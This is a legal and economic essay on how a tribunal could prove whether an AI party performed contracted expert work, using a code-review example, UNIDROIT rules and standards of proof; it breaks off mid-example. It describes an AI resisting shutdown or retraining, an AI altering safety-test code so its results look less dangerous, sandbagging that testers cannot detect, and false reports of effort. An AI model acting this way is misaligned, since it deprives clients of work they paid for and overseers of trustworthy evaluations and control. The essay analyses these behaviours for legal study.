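# Proving Whether an AI Did the Work It Was Contracted to Do

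## Contracts with AI parties and work that is hard to judge

Proof of performance is the part of contract law that deals with a common dispute in which one side claims to have done what it promised, the other side denies it, and an outsider has to decide. The decision is easy for ordinary goods such as chairs, which anyone can count. Expert work is harder to judge. People hire a security reviewer, a researcher or a forecaster because they cannot do the work themselves, and someone who cannot do the work often cannot judge it either.

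AI systems now do some of this work, and a few scholars propose that AI systems should one day sell it in their own name, under contracts that courts would enforce for and against them. If an AI then claimed its fee and the client said the work was bad, someone would have to prove whether it was. If the evidence were weak, a court could let a dishonest AI keep money it hadn't earned or deny an honest AI its fee.

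### Contracts, performance and breach

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. Each side promises something. For example, a painter promises to paint a fence by Friday, and the owner promises to pay $1,000. Performance means doing what the contract promised, and breach means failing to do so without a legal excuse. A painter who stays at home all week is in breach. If the painter arrives on time but the owner has locked the gate, the owner's conduct excuses the failure.

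The wronged side can take a breach to a tribunal, which can be a court, an arbitrator (a private judge the parties choose) or an appointed expert who decides the dispute. The usual remedy is expectation damages, enough money to put the wronged side where it would have been if the contract had been performed. If the painter never comes and a replacement charges 1,200 dollars, an owner who has paid nothing can claim the 200 dollars above the agreed price. If the painter does the work and the owner doesn't pay, the painter can usually claim the agreed price. A client who has paid for bad work may just want a refund.

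Before the tribunal orders any of this, it has to find out what the contract promised and whether the party did it. Both are easy for a fence, because the contract specifies the fence and the due date, and a photograph can show whether it was built by then.

### What the law allows an AI to do today

An AI system cannot currently own property or be a party to a contract. According to *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a guest commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons, meaning holders of their own rights and duties. A company is a legal person even though it is not human, so it can own a building, sign a lease and sue its tenant. Nobody has settled whether an AI counts in law as a product, a service or something else.

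In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein write that an AI system is the property of whoever creates it, and that the owner may copy, alter or delete it at will. A person who promises an AI something in return for its work can break the promise without penalty. If the person keeps the promise, the owner can take the proceeds. The owner can also promise the AI a share and then withhold it.

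Some US states have passed laws excluding AI from legal personhood, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. Under Tennessee's act, the word "person" in the state code does not include artificial intelligence, software or any type of machine (FastDemocracy, *HB 849*, 2025). Other proposals have not become law. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and prohibit them from obtaining legal personhood, and James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported in September on a similar plan by a Kentucky state representative. These laws change little immediately, since AI systems had no rights to lose. AI Frontiers argues that their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood in a later case. The commentary opposes the bans as premature, though it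 also doubts that today's language models should have legal personhood.

When an AI does paid work today, the contract is between people or companies. Suppose a bank buys a security review from a consulting firm, and the firm uses an AI to carry it out. The bank can sue the firm if the review is bad, and the firm can sue the bank if it isn't paid. The AI is treated as a tool, and the firm may try to pass on its loss under a separate contract with the AI's developer. Disputes in which the AI itself is a party remain hypothetical, but it is already hard to prove whether the work was done properly, because the firm's signature doesn't help the bank judge the review.

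### The proposal to give AIs contract rights

Salib and Goldstein argue that, for the sake of human safety, the law should give artificial general intelligence (AGI) the right to make contracts, hold property and bring basic tort claims, which are claims for compensation for wrongful harm. They define AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable tasks. They published a short version of the argument in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024), and the full article appeared in the *Virginia Law Review* in 2026.

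Salib and Goldstein start from a company that owns a capable AI whose goals only partly match the company's. The company will want to switch the AI off or retrain it. If the AI pursues its goals consistently, it has reason to resist, and a company that foresees this has more reason to act first. In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

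On this argument, threats of punishment do not help because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing further to lose. A human promise never to delete the AI does not help much either, because keeping it would burden humans and bring them little, so the AI would have little reason to believe it. Trade is more promising because both sides gain from it. A single peace treaty would be useless, since if one side broke it by destroying the other, no court would remain to enforce it. Small bargains could work. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it liked.

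Salib and Goldstein concede that the scheme fails once an AI is so powerful that it risks nothing in a conflict, or once people have nothing left to sell that the AI needs. They also concede that contract rights could help an AI amass the resources for a later attack. They answer that the law could attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on buying weapons, and that an AI with property would have something to lose by breaking those duties.

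### The goods game, and what the court has to know

Salib and Goldstein use a small model they call the goods game to show what a contract does. A buyer can pay or not pay, and a seller can deliver or not deliver. In each pair below, the first number is the buyer's payoff and the second is the seller's.

| What the parties do | No enforceable contract | Enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer does not pay, seller does not deliver | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
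| Buyer does not pay, seller delivers | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Buyer pays, seller does not deliver | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Buyer pays, seller delivers | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

The 3s in the bottom row come from a buyer who values the goods at 6 and pays 3 for them. Without a contract, neither side gets 3. The buyer does better by keeping the money whether the seller delivers (5 against 3) or not (1 against 0). The seller likewise does better by not delivering, whatever the buyer does. Each side expects the other to cheat, so they do not trade, and each is left with 1.

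Enforcement changes only the two middle rows. A buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay now faces a lawsuit, and the court orders her to pay damages and some litigation costs. Her payoff drops from 5 to 2, below the 3 she gets by paying, while the seller's rises from 0 to 2. Each party now does better by keeping the contract, whatever the other does. The combined payoff in each of those rows falls from 5 to 4, which fits the idea that a lawsuit uses up some of the value at stake.

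All of this depends on a court being able to tell which row the parties are in. Salib and Goldstein describe the legal system as a neutral third party that forces the defaulter to pay, and they call small bargains between humans and AIs "readily enforceable via ordinary legal process". That is reasonable for some bargains. A data centre can meter the computing power it supplies, and clinical trials can test a vaccine, though slowly.

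When an AI sells a forecast or a security review, it hands over a document even if it skimps on the work. "Does not deliver" then becomes "delivers poor work", and the court has to judge quality instead of only checking for a delivery. If it cannot judge quality, it needs a fallback rule. If it orders payment whenever a document has arrived, an AI that skimps collects the full fee, and the third row goes back to 0 and 5. If it lets the client keep the money whenever the client complains, the client can take good work without paying, and the second row goes back to 5 and 0. Either rule restores one half of the original dilemma, and a party who foresees this will not sign. If the court judges correctly most of the time, the payoffs fall somewhere between the two columns of the table.

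The gap also affects the larger argument about peace. Salib and Goldstein calculate that 1,667 trades at 3 points each bring each side more than the 5,000 points it could win by attacking. If trade breaks down, each side earns 1 point a round and needs more than 5,000 rounds to exceed that total. The figures are schematic, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, but they clearly imply that the case for AI contract rights is strongest for work that a court can judge.

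Salib and Goldstein note some substitutes for courts. A buyer and seller can sometimes exchange goods and money at the same moment, and informal norms and reputation settle disputes well in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly. They expect the market for AI work to be large, complex and impersonal, where these substitutes are weaker. Reputation also works less well here because a client who cannot tell good work from bad has nothing reliable to report to the next client.

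### Paying a possibly misaligned AI for safety work

Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a narrower proposal that needs no change in the law. A small group of researchers wants developers to offer payment, which might be money or computing power, to AIs that may be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. In return, the AI would do its job in good faith or hand over evidence of its own misalignment. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, thinks legal rights for AIs would make the deals more enforceable over time but are not strictly necessary.

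The simplest offer in Transformer's account is a prompt that promises a defined reward for doing something verifiable. For example, an AI might admit that it spent two weeks altering the code behind a safety test so that its own results looked less dangerous, which researchers can confirm by checking the code. It is much harder to reward an AI for not sandbagging, which is deliberately doing worse than one can while appearing to try, because a researcher who sees a mediocre result cannot easily tell whether the AI could have done better. Some researchers would therefore delay the reward for such work until it has been checked.

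An AI also has reason to distrust a developer's offer. Developers often place AIs in invented situations to see how they behave, so the offer could be another test. Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton have proposed that laboratories mark genuine offers with a credible "honest" tag and compensate AIs that they deceive in safety evaluations.

It is also unclear how much payment matters to current AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks, in some cases with a donation of up to 4,000 dollars to causes of its choice. The model took the offered deal more than three quarters of the time, and the researchers paid. But the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to pass its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. One experiment on one model is not conclusive, but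 this one does not support the idea that an AI will work harder for a fee.

### Observable, verifiable and credence quality

Economists distinguish between observable and verifiable facts about contracted work. A fact is observable if the parties themselves know it, and verifiable if a party can prove it to a court or other outside judge at reasonable cost.

Suppose a mechanic repairs a car that rattles on cold mornings, but the owner hears the rattle again after collecting it, and the mechanic hears it too on a ride together. The failure is observable because both of them have heard it. At the hearing, on a warm afternoon, the car is silent, the mechanic denies everything, and the owner has no recording. The failure is therefore not verifiable, or at least not easily. If the owner had asked the mechanic to leave the old part in the boot, at least the claim "I replaced the part" would have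 been both observable and verifiable. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a survey of the economics of expert services, opens with the advice to ask for the replaced part.

A credence good is a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added the category in 1973 to an older classification that included search goods, which a buyer can judge before buying, and experience goods, which a buyer can judge by using them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer attribute the problem to the expert knowing more than the customer about what the customer needs. If a mechanic replaces the whole engine of a car that needed only an adjustment, the car runs and the driver cannot tell the difference. Similarly, a taxi passenger who doesn't know the city cannot tell whether the driver took an unnecessarily long route.

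The owner of the rattling car knows that the mechanic failed and can at least go elsewhere next time, whether or not a court would help, but the owner who bought a needless engine leaves satisfied and may recommend the garage. Some evidence suggests that sellers take advantage of buyers who can't tell. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family, and a US Department of Transportation survey which estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. Both figures are decades old, and the Swiss one could partly reflect differences in health, but both suggest that customers are sold work they don't need.

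Hard-to-evaluate work is work whose quality the client cannot judge reliably at reasonable cost when it is delivered. It includes credence goods, whose quality the client may still not know years later. It also includes work such as a forecast of next year's wheat price, which anyone can compare with the market twelve months later.

Markets for credence goods do not always fail. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that experts have an incentive to set prices that make honesty profitable when customers are alike, when the customer is in effect committed to letting the expert who makes the diagnosis also do the repair, and when the law or the facts let the customer hold the expert to either the work or the result. A customer who pays only if the car runs will not get too little repair, but the mechanic may do a small job and bill for a large one. A customer who can check which job the mechanic did,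 for example by finding the old part in the boot, will not pay for an engine that was never installed, but may pay for one that the car did not need. Every earlier model in their survey assumes that the customer has one of these two protections, so none covers an expert when neither the work nor the result can be verified.

### The code review

A software company hires an AI to review its product's large codebase and report every serious security flaw. Suppose the law allows the AI itself to be the party to this contract and keep its fee. The AI reports twelve flaws.

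In the first version, the company pays. A year later, attackers break in through a thirteenth flaw that the report did not mention, and the company wants its money back.

In version two the company refuses to pay. It calls the review superficial. In fact the AI was careful, and it wants its fee.

Anyone with the right skills can verify that each of the twelve reported flaws is real. But the company paid for a review that would find every flaw, and verifying twelve doesn't show that there are no others. To find out, the company would have to commission a second review at least as good as the first, and then it would face the same question about the second one. It also can't learn much by using the software because, unlike a badly repaired car, which breaks down on the road, a program with an undiscovered hole runs normally until somebody finds the hole.

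At best, the AI knows whether it read the code carefully, but the company does not. On the day of delivery, even the AI may not know whether a thirteenth flaw exists, because a careful reviewer can miss something. A mechanic who looks under the bonnet generally does know what is wrong with the car, so in this respect the code review is a worse case than the standard examples of a credence good.

A code review also gives the customer neither of the usual ready-made ways to check the work. A car owner can ask for the old part and turn the key to see whether the repair worked, but the company has no replaced part to inspect and no equally simple test of whether the code is safe. If the AI skimped and a careful review would have caught a thirteenth serious flaw, the company got less thorough work than it needed, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call undertreatment. If the AI skimped but the code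 had only twelve serious flaws, the company got all the review it needed and paid too much for it, which they call overcharging. The report lists the same twelve flaws in both cases, and it would also list the same twelve if the AI had spent weeks on every file and found no others.

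## What counts as breach: promises of a result, of care and of honest effort

Whether the company in the code review has a claim depends on what the AI promised. If the AI promised to find every serious flaw, it broke the promise by missing one, but the same report may have kept a promise of only a careful review. The answer can also differ between the break-in dispute, which is over the thirteenth flaw, and the fee dispute, which is over a careful review that the company won't pay for.

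An AI could promise a specified result, reasonable care, best efforts, or an honest report of what it did and how sure it is. The law already has rules for the first three, and in some countries doctors and lawyers owe a duty to inform that resembles honest reporting. These rules govern contracts between people and companies, so applying them to an AI as a party is an analogy.

### A specified result

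The UNIDROIT Principles (UNIDROIT, 2016) are model rules for international commercial contracts, published by an intergovernmental institute. Businesses can adopt them in a contract, and arbitrators can use them to fill gaps. Under Article 5.1.4, a party that promised a specific result must achieve it, while a party that promised best efforts must make the efforts that a reasonable person of the same kind would make in the same circumstances.

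The official comments to the Principles, collected in Unilex's *Preamble (Purpose of the Principles)*, give the example of two distributors. One promises to sell 15,000 items in a year and sells 13,000, so it has failed, however hard it worked. The other promises its best efforts to expand sales, so a tribunal has to look at its advertising, customer visits and service.

If the AI promised to report every serious flaw, the company in the break-in dispute has to prove that the thirteenth flaw was serious, that the report omitted it, and that the flaw was already in the code during the review, because a later update could have introduced it. The company does not have to prove anything about how the AI worked. The AI's main defense is a legal excuse such as force majeure, an outside event that it could neither foresee nor avoid.

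The same promise works badly in the fee dispute, because the careful AI cannot prove that it found every serious flaw and the company cannot identify one that the AI missed.

A tribunal would be reluctant to read "review our code" as a guarantee. Under Article 5.1.5, it would consider the wording, the price and other terms, the usual risk of failure, and how far the client can influence the work. In an example from the comments in Unilex, a space agency agrees to launch a satellite when 22% of past launches have failed, so the client cannot expect a guarantee of success. A supplier that agrees to deliver 20 tons of steel on 30 June does guarantee delivery, because delivering steel is simple. A code review is more like the launch, since skilled reviewers also miss flaws. If the company let the AI see only part of the code, that would also count against a guarantee. An unusually high price,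 or a clause that ties payment to success, would suggest one.

A contract can also combine a general duty of effort with duties to achieve specific results. Afid, a French company, hired the consulting firm CSD, which promised to "deploy all means and efforts" and agreed to a list of yearly activities. France's Court of Cassation treated the main duty as one of effort and the listed tasks, which had a fixed schedule, as duties of result. An AI could likewise promise to take care over the whole codebase and guarantee that it will scan every file with a named tool. The client could then prove a breach by finding one unscanned file.

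Cautious wording does not always protect the party making a promise. In another French case, the courier SFMI had promised only its best efforts to deliver a construction bid on time. The bid arrived late and the customer lost the contract. The court held that SFMI owed timely delivery whatever its terms said, because an express courier service would otherwise be pointless.

### Reasonable care

The French legal scholar René Demogue proposed the distinction between promises of a result and promises of effort in the 1920s. Most lawyers then thought that a claimant had to prove both non-performance and fault. Demogue argued that courts should presume fault when a party misses a promised result, but require proof of fault when a party promised only to use suitable means. French courts adopted the distinction, starting with the Mercier decision on the liability of doctors in 1936. DiMatteo, Infantino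 and colleagues (2025), in *Role of Effort in Contract Performance*, report that most French contracts now create duties of result, while professional services usually create duties of means. A client who sues a professional over a duty of means must prove that the professional tried less hard than a reasonable person would have in the same circumstances.

Lando (2004) explains in *Non-Performance (Breach) of Contracts* that a doctor who makes proper efforts has performed the contract even if the patient is not cured. The patient bears the risk of a bad outcome. Professional negligence law, which covers professionals who fall below the standard of their profession, works the same way. A patient's death does not by itself prove that the surgeon was careless, because patients sometimes die even when the surgeon is careful.

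If the AI promised reasonable care, the thirteenth flaw does not prove breach. The company has to prove what a reasonable reviewer would have done with this code and that the AI did less. It might show that any competent reviewer would have examined the password-reset code and that the AI never opened it. To recover its losses from the break-in, the company would also have to show that proper care would have revealed the flaw the attackers used. If most careful reviewers would have missed that flaw, the AI's carelessness elsewhere did not cause the break-in.

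In the fee dispute, the company has to say what specifically the AI failed to do that made its work "superficial". The twelve real flaws the AI found are some evidence of care, though weak evidence if they were easy to find. But an honest AI is better off than if it had guaranteed a result, because care consists of actions, such as opening files and running tests, that can in principle be proved.

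When a contract does not fix the quality of the work, Article 5.1.6 requires work that is reasonable and not below average. Under the comments, the average usually depends on what the market offers at the time of performance, including any recent technological advance. So if a much better system finds the thirteenth flaw a year later, that does not show that the review was below average when the AI delivered it. The requirement that the work be reasonable protects the client in a market where average work is poor.

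### Best efforts

The UNIDROIT Principles define best efforts by what a reasonable person would do, so under them a promise of best efforts adds little to a promise of reasonable care. American courts have been less consistent. According to DiMatteo and colleagues, some courts look at the party's own capabilities. Judge Friendly observed in Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing that New York law requires a party to act in good faith in light of its own capabilities, and the court in a case about a bank and a power company asked whether a party had used its own abilities and resources to the utmost. Other courts ask what an average, prudent and comparable business would do. DiMatteo and colleagues conclude that courts mix the two approaches and that best efforts in practice means reasonable efforts.

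The choice of test rarely matters much when one brewery is compared with a similar one, but it could matter a lot for an AI whose abilities are far above or below those of other reviewers. If the test is the AI's own capabilities, the company in the break-in dispute has to prove that this AI could have found the thirteenth flaw, not just that a human expert would have. A weak AI that tried its hardest has performed, even if its report is poor, and the client bears the consequences of having chosen it. A strong AI can be in breach even if its report is better than any human's.

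In the fee dispute, the careful AI would say it did all it could, and the company could answer that a system this capable should have found more. Neither side can settle this by comparing the report with ordinary work.

### Honest reporting

French courts have gradually come to require doctors, lawyers and notaries to inform their clients fully about the risks of their services. DiMatteo and colleagues describe this as an implied duty of result that professionals cannot exclude by contract. A surgeon who operates carefully is not liable if the operation fails, but is liable if they did not warn the patient that it might.

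An AI could likewise promise a true account of its work, and the client would have to prove that a statement in it was false. Suppose the AI reports that it read every file in the payment system, but it never opened the file containing the thirteenth flaw. It has broken its promise, whether or not it would have spotted the flaw. If it had truthfully reported skipping the file, it would have kept that promise, and the company could have paid someone else to check the file. Skipping it might still breach a separate promise of care. In the fee dispute, the company can challenge specific claims in the report.

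Statements of confidence are harder to test. If the AI reports that it is 90% sure no other serious flaw remains, the thirteenth flaw does not show that the figure was dishonest, because an AI with accurate figures will be wrong in one such case out of ten. A tribunal would need a longer record. If the AI had said the same about 200 programs, about 20 should have had serious flaws. If 80 did, its confidence was clearly too high, though it may still have believed the figure. The parties therefore need to decide whether the AI promises an accurate figure, which a long record can test, or a sincere one, which depends on what the AI believed at the time.

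A contract for work has to promise more than honest reporting. Otherwise, an AI that looks at the code for four minutes and truthfully reports that it did so would have fulfilled the contract.

### When payment depends on the client's satisfaction

A client who cannot define good work may agree to pay only if satisfied. Lawyers call this a condition, which the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, defines as an uncertain event that must happen before a party has to perform (reprinted in Open Casebook's *Breach*). If the client is not satisfied, it does not yet owe the fee, but its dissatisfaction alone does not mean that the AI has broken a promise or owes damages.

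The leading American discussion is the Supreme Court of California's *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958). Peter Mattei, a property developer, agreed to buy Amelia Hopper's land for $57,500, provided that he first obtained satisfactory leases for a planned shopping centre. Hopper backed out, and the trial court ruled that there was no contract because Mattei could escape the agreement whenever he liked. The Supreme Court disagreed. When a satisfaction clause concerns commercial quality or whether something works, the court asks whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. When it concerns taste or judgment, the client's honest dissatisfaction is enough. The court treated the leases as a matter of judgment because they involved too many factors for a reasonable-person test, including rents, renewal options and the tenants' finances. In either category, the client must be dissatisfied with the performance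 and cannot use the clause to escape a deal it has come to regret.

In Morin v. Baystone (Justia), a builder removed a subcontractor's siding from a General Motors building and refused to pay the remaining $23,000. The subcontractor sued and won. The judge had told the jury to ask whether a reasonable owner should have been satisfied, not whether General Motors actually was. *Satisfactory*, a drafting guide from Adams Drafting, warns that "satisfactory to Acme" could mean either standard. It suggests "reasonably satisfactory" for the objective standard, which courts prefer when the wording is unclear.

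A satisfaction clause could leave the honest AI in the fee dispute without its money. The AI would argue that a security review tests whether something works, so the company's dissatisfaction has to be reasonable. But a review involves many considerations, as the leases did, and a court might decide that honest dissatisfaction is enough. A company that cannot judge the work may be honestly dissatisfied with an excellent review. If the company is only pretending to be dissatisfied, the AI has to prove what the company really thought. Article 5.3.3 of the UNIDROIT Principles gives the AI some help, because a party that blocks a condition in bad faith cannot rely on the condition's failure. A company could therefore hardly refuse to open the report and then claim to be dissatisfied with it. The clause has no effect in the break-in dispute, where the company was satisfied and paid.

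### Comparing an AI with a reasonable reviewer

A tribunal that compares an AI with "a reasonable person of the same kind" has to decide what kind that is. Human reviewers are the obvious choice because courts know how to find and question them. But a human standard may be far too low for a system that reads in an afternoon a codebase that would take a person months, and it could be too high for tasks that people find easy but an AI may fail.

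Comparing the AI with copies of itself has a different weakness, because if every copy skips tedious files, skipping them becomes the standard. Other AI systems on the market are the closest match to the "average" in Article 5.1.6, but they can differ widely in price and ability.

The official comments suggest a way to choose. Under them, a highly specialised firm that the client selected for its expertise must meet a higher standard. In one example, a company holds a banquet in a country with mediocre cooking and orders the food from a renowned restaurant in Paris. The company is entitled to the Parisian restaurant's average standard, whatever the local standard. On this reasoning, a client who hires one of the strongest AI systems can hold it to the standard of the strongest systems. If only one system is that strong, though, it has no peers to be compared with, and the test of reasonable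 care becomes a test of its own capabilities.

The cost of computing also matters. A human reviewer tires, but an AI can reread the same code for as long as someone pays for the computing. Suppose the code contains sixteen serious flaws, each complete reading finds half of those that remain, and each reading costs $2,000. Two readings find twelve flaws, a third finds two more and a fourth finds one. If the fee is $5,000, the AI makes $1,000 by stopping after two readings and loses $1,000 by doing a third, so stopping seems reasonable. If the fee is $50,000, stopping after two seems careless. Article 5.1.5 already treats the price as a clue to what a party promised, and with an AI it could also indicate how much care the client bought. If the contract does not mention computing, the tribunal has to guess how much care that was.

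Standards are hardest to set for tasks that no human can do. The tribunal in the satellite example knows that 22% of launches failed and knows what precautions engineers normally take. Suppose instead that an AI agrees to check a computer chip with billions of components for a deliberately hidden weakness, and no person or machine has ever completed such a check. Nobody knows how often careful attempts fail or what steps they include, so the tribunal can require reasonable care but has nothing to compare the AI's work with.

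### Sandbagging

An AI that sandbags breaks a promise to use its capabilities fully. It may also fall short of reasonable care, and if it reports that it did its best, the report is false. To prove sandbagging, a claimant has to show that the AI could have done better and held back on purpose.

An expert can judge an AI's ability only from what it does, and an AI that held back on the job may have the same reason to hold back when a court-appointed expert tests it. Researchers have found that some AI systems can deliberately underperform in tests, and that outsiders cannot reliably detect it. A better result in a later test doesn't prove that the AI held back on the job, because it may have had clearer instructions, more computing power or a rough idea of where the flaw was. An AI can also give different answers to the same question, so finding the flaw once shows that it could find it, but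 not that it normally would have.

It is also hard to show that the AI held back on purpose. Courts infer human intentions from motives and conduct, so they would have little difficulty with a human reviewer who took money from the attackers and then ignored an obvious flaw. An AI's motives are much less clear, and it may pursue different goals under different instructions. Its training may have rewarded short answers, so that it stops early out of something like habit, without any plan to cheat the client. The AI's own explanation may be dishonest or mistaken. A record of its reasoning might help, if the record reflects what actually caused the behaviour.

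Claimants usually do not have to prove intention to show breach. A reviewer that skips half the files is in breach whether the cause was laziness, confusion or hostility. In common-law systems such as those of England and the United States, liability for breach is generally strict, so the reasons for the failure do not matter. Where fault matters, as in French duties of means, the claimant has to prove that the other party fell short of reasonable efforts.

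Intention can affect what happens after a breach. DiMatteo and colleagues report that some American courts refuse to award a party the value of its partial work if its breach was wilful. An AI that deliberately stopped halfway through a code review might therefore get nothing, while one that broke down at the same point might recover something. The idea is controversial, and in 1975 the English Law Commission doubted that the term "wilful" breach suited English law. Intention would also matter if the contract required the AI to act in good faith or to give a sincere estimate.

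An objective test of effort compares the AI's work with what a reasonable reviewer would have done, so the AI's intention doesn't matter. The test also requires evidence only of what comparable reviewers can do, which is easier to establish than what this AI could do. The drawback is that the AI may hold back to the level of its peers without failing the test. Suppose the code contains twenty serious flaws. A competent reviewer would find ten, the AI could find eighteen, and it deliberately reports twelve. If effort is measured by the number of flaws reported, whether the AI is in breach depends on what was promised.

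| What the AI promised | Is the report a breach? | What the company has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Every serious flaw | Yes | The report omitted a serious flaw |
| Reasonable care, compared with a competent reviewer | No | It cannot succeed, because the AI did better than the reviewer |
| Best efforts, judged by the AI's own capabilities | Yes | The AI could have found more |
| An honest report | Only if the AI falsely claimed to have done its best | The claim was false, which also requires proof that the AI could have found more |

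The objective test may be good enough for an ordinary client, since the client received a better review than a competent reviewer would have provided. It is less suitable for a developer that pays a possibly misaligned AI for safety research, because the developer wants the AI's full ability. An objective test can come closer to requiring that ability if the client hired the AI for a particular skill. Under the comments to Article 5.1.6, a tribunal can consider the qualifications for which the client chose the other party. If the AI won the job by showing that it finds nine out of ten flaws in similar code, the tribunal can use that record as the standard without asking why the AI fell short. The record is not an adequate standard if the AI has hidden its ability from the start.

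### Doctors, lawyers and auditors

A sceptic could say that none of this is new. Judges cannot perform heart surgery or audit a bank, yet they decide whether surgeons and auditors did their jobs properly. They can call on expert witnesses, and they don't treat every bad outcome as a breach. On this view, courts could judge an AI's code review as they judge other professional work.

Much of this is right, and two Chinese cases that DiMatteo and colleagues discuss illustrate it. A Shanghai court held an estate agency liable after it failed to check the identity of a house's sellers and assigned the work to an unqualified employee, who did not verify who owned the house or ensure that a neutral party held the down payment. In another case, Hu Fengbin, an independent company director, had voted to certify an annual report that turned out to be false. He challenged the securities regulator, arguing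 that he was not an accountant and had relied on the auditors. The court answered that he could have studied the accounts, asked questions and produced evidence of a careful review. Both courts looked at the steps that someone in that position should have taken. A tribunal could do the same for an AI that reviews ordinary business software, because human security reviewers do this work and could say which steps matter.

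The existing system does not set a high standard, however. Doctors have long been liable for negligence, yet the Swiss figures on surgery suggest that patients without medical knowledge still had operations they didn't need. Professional negligence law is also designed mainly for carelessness. A tired doctor makes mistakes in many places, including some where colleagues will notice, while an AI that wanted to do bad work could choose the parts that nobody was likely to check.

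The comparison with peers fails most clearly when no human can do the work. Courts can judge a surgeon because thousands of other surgeons, most of them trained in similar ways, can say what they would have done. For the chip with billions of components, a human expert could spot an elementary mistake but could not say what a thorough check would have included. Another AI capable of the same work might be able to, but the court would have to decide whether its judgment was any good. A promise of reasonable care would therefore be almost impossible to enforce. The chip's buyer could still enforce a promise to run 400 named tests, or prove that the AI lied about having run them, because neither claim requires a peer.

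## How certain the tribunal must be, and what its mistakes do to both sides

Even when a contract clearly states what the AI promised, the tribunal will seldom be certain whether the AI did it. Because the evidence is incomplete, the tribunal will sometimes find a breach when the work was good and sometimes miss one when the work was bad. The standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence must be before the tribunal finds a breach. A stricter standard reduces wrongful findings against careful AIs but increases the number of careless ones that keep their fees.

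### Standards of proof

In a contract dispute, an American court normally asks whether breach is more likely than not, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence, or in England the balance of probabilities. A court that thinks breach is 51% likely should find breach. Criminal courts convict only if guilt is beyond reasonable doubt, a far higher standard with no official number. American courts also use an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, for some serious accusations in civil cases, including fraud in many states.

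In the code review, if the company alleges only that the AI skipped half the files, it has to show that this is more likely than not. If it alleges that the AI held back on purpose and lied about it, a court might treat the claim as fraud and require clear and convincing evidence of something already very hard to prove. The company would usually do better to allege only that the AI skipped the files.

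*Deterrence vs Judicial Error* describes the standard of proof in civil-law systems, such as those of France and Germany, as higher than the common-law standard but somewhat imprecise. It argues that the common-law standard suits a legal system whose main aim is to give people good incentives, while the civil-law standard puts more weight on avoiding mistakes.

That is a surprising defence of the common-law standard, because the standard is usually justified as minimising mistakes. On that reasoning, if the evidence makes breach 57% likely, the tribunal should find breach, because finding breach would be wrong 43% of the time and dismissing the claim would be wrong 57% of the time. Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow (2024) points out that this reasoning works only if people behave the same way whatever the tribunal does. If they respond to the rule, a tribunal would make the fewest mistakes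 by never finding anyone liable, because nobody would sue and it would have no cases to get wrong.

Kaplow compares the 50% threshold with medical decisions. No doctor would recommend vitamins and brain surgery at the same probability of benefit, because the consequences of being wrong are different. He argues that when courts exist to influence behaviour, the threshold should depend on how much harmful conduct a lower threshold would deter and how much good conduct it would discourage. For an AI's work, the harmful conduct is skimping, and the good conduct is careful work that an honest AI would stop offering if it kept losing its fee.

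### The argument that hard-to-evaluate work cannot be enforced

*Legal Error* (Schwartz, 1998) describes a model, developed by Ivan Png and, in *Legal Error, Litigation, and the Incentive to Obey the Law* (1989), by Polinsky and Shavell, in which a person's only choice is whether to comply with a rule or violate it. In this model, courts make violation more attractive when they sometimes let violators off, which lowers the expected penalty for violating, and when they sometimes punish people who complied, which raises the expected penalty for complying.

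An AI's legal incentive to do careful work depends on the gap between the detection rate, which is the probability that the tribunal finds breach after bad work, and the wrongful-finding rate, which is the probability that it finds breach after good work. Suppose an AI loses $40,000 if the tribunal finds breach. If the rates are 90% and 10%, skimping raises its expected loss from $4,000 to $36,000. If both rates are 60%, the AI expects to lose $24,000 either way, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to be careful.

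This leads to an argument that contracts for hard-to-evaluate work cannot be enforced at all:

1. An AI that cares only about its earnings will do careful work only if it earns at least as much that way as by skimping.
2. Skimping costs less, so a tribunal can make careful work pay only if it finds breach more often after skimped work than after careful work.
3. When work is hard to evaluate, no tribunal can tell skimped work from careful work, so it finds breach equally often after both.
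4. The AI therefore skimps. A client who expects this has no reason to pay, and a client who has already paid is as likely to win a refund after careful work as after skimped work.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and it applies to more than a tribunal that decides at random. It also applies to the two fallback rules from the goods game, because both rates are 0% for a tribunal that always orders payment on delivery and 100% for one that always believes the client.

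Premise 1 is an assumption about motives, and some sellers are honest even when cheating would be profitable. Premise 2 is true but understates what enforcement needs. If a tribunal finds breach only slightly more often after bad work, the AI has only a slight reason to be careful, which may not be enough to make careful work worthwhile. Premise 3 is too strong, because even a poor expert will notice some bad work, such as a report that describes files the program does not contain. It would be better to say that tribunals judge such work badly, and then ask how badly they can judge it before the contract fails.

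### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented and are in thousands of dollars. A careful review is worth 120 to the client and costs the AI 40, mostly in computing. A skimped review is worthless and costs the AI 10. The client pays 45 in advance. If the tribunal finds breach, the AI repays 40, which is its stake. Bringing a claim costs the client 5, win or lose.

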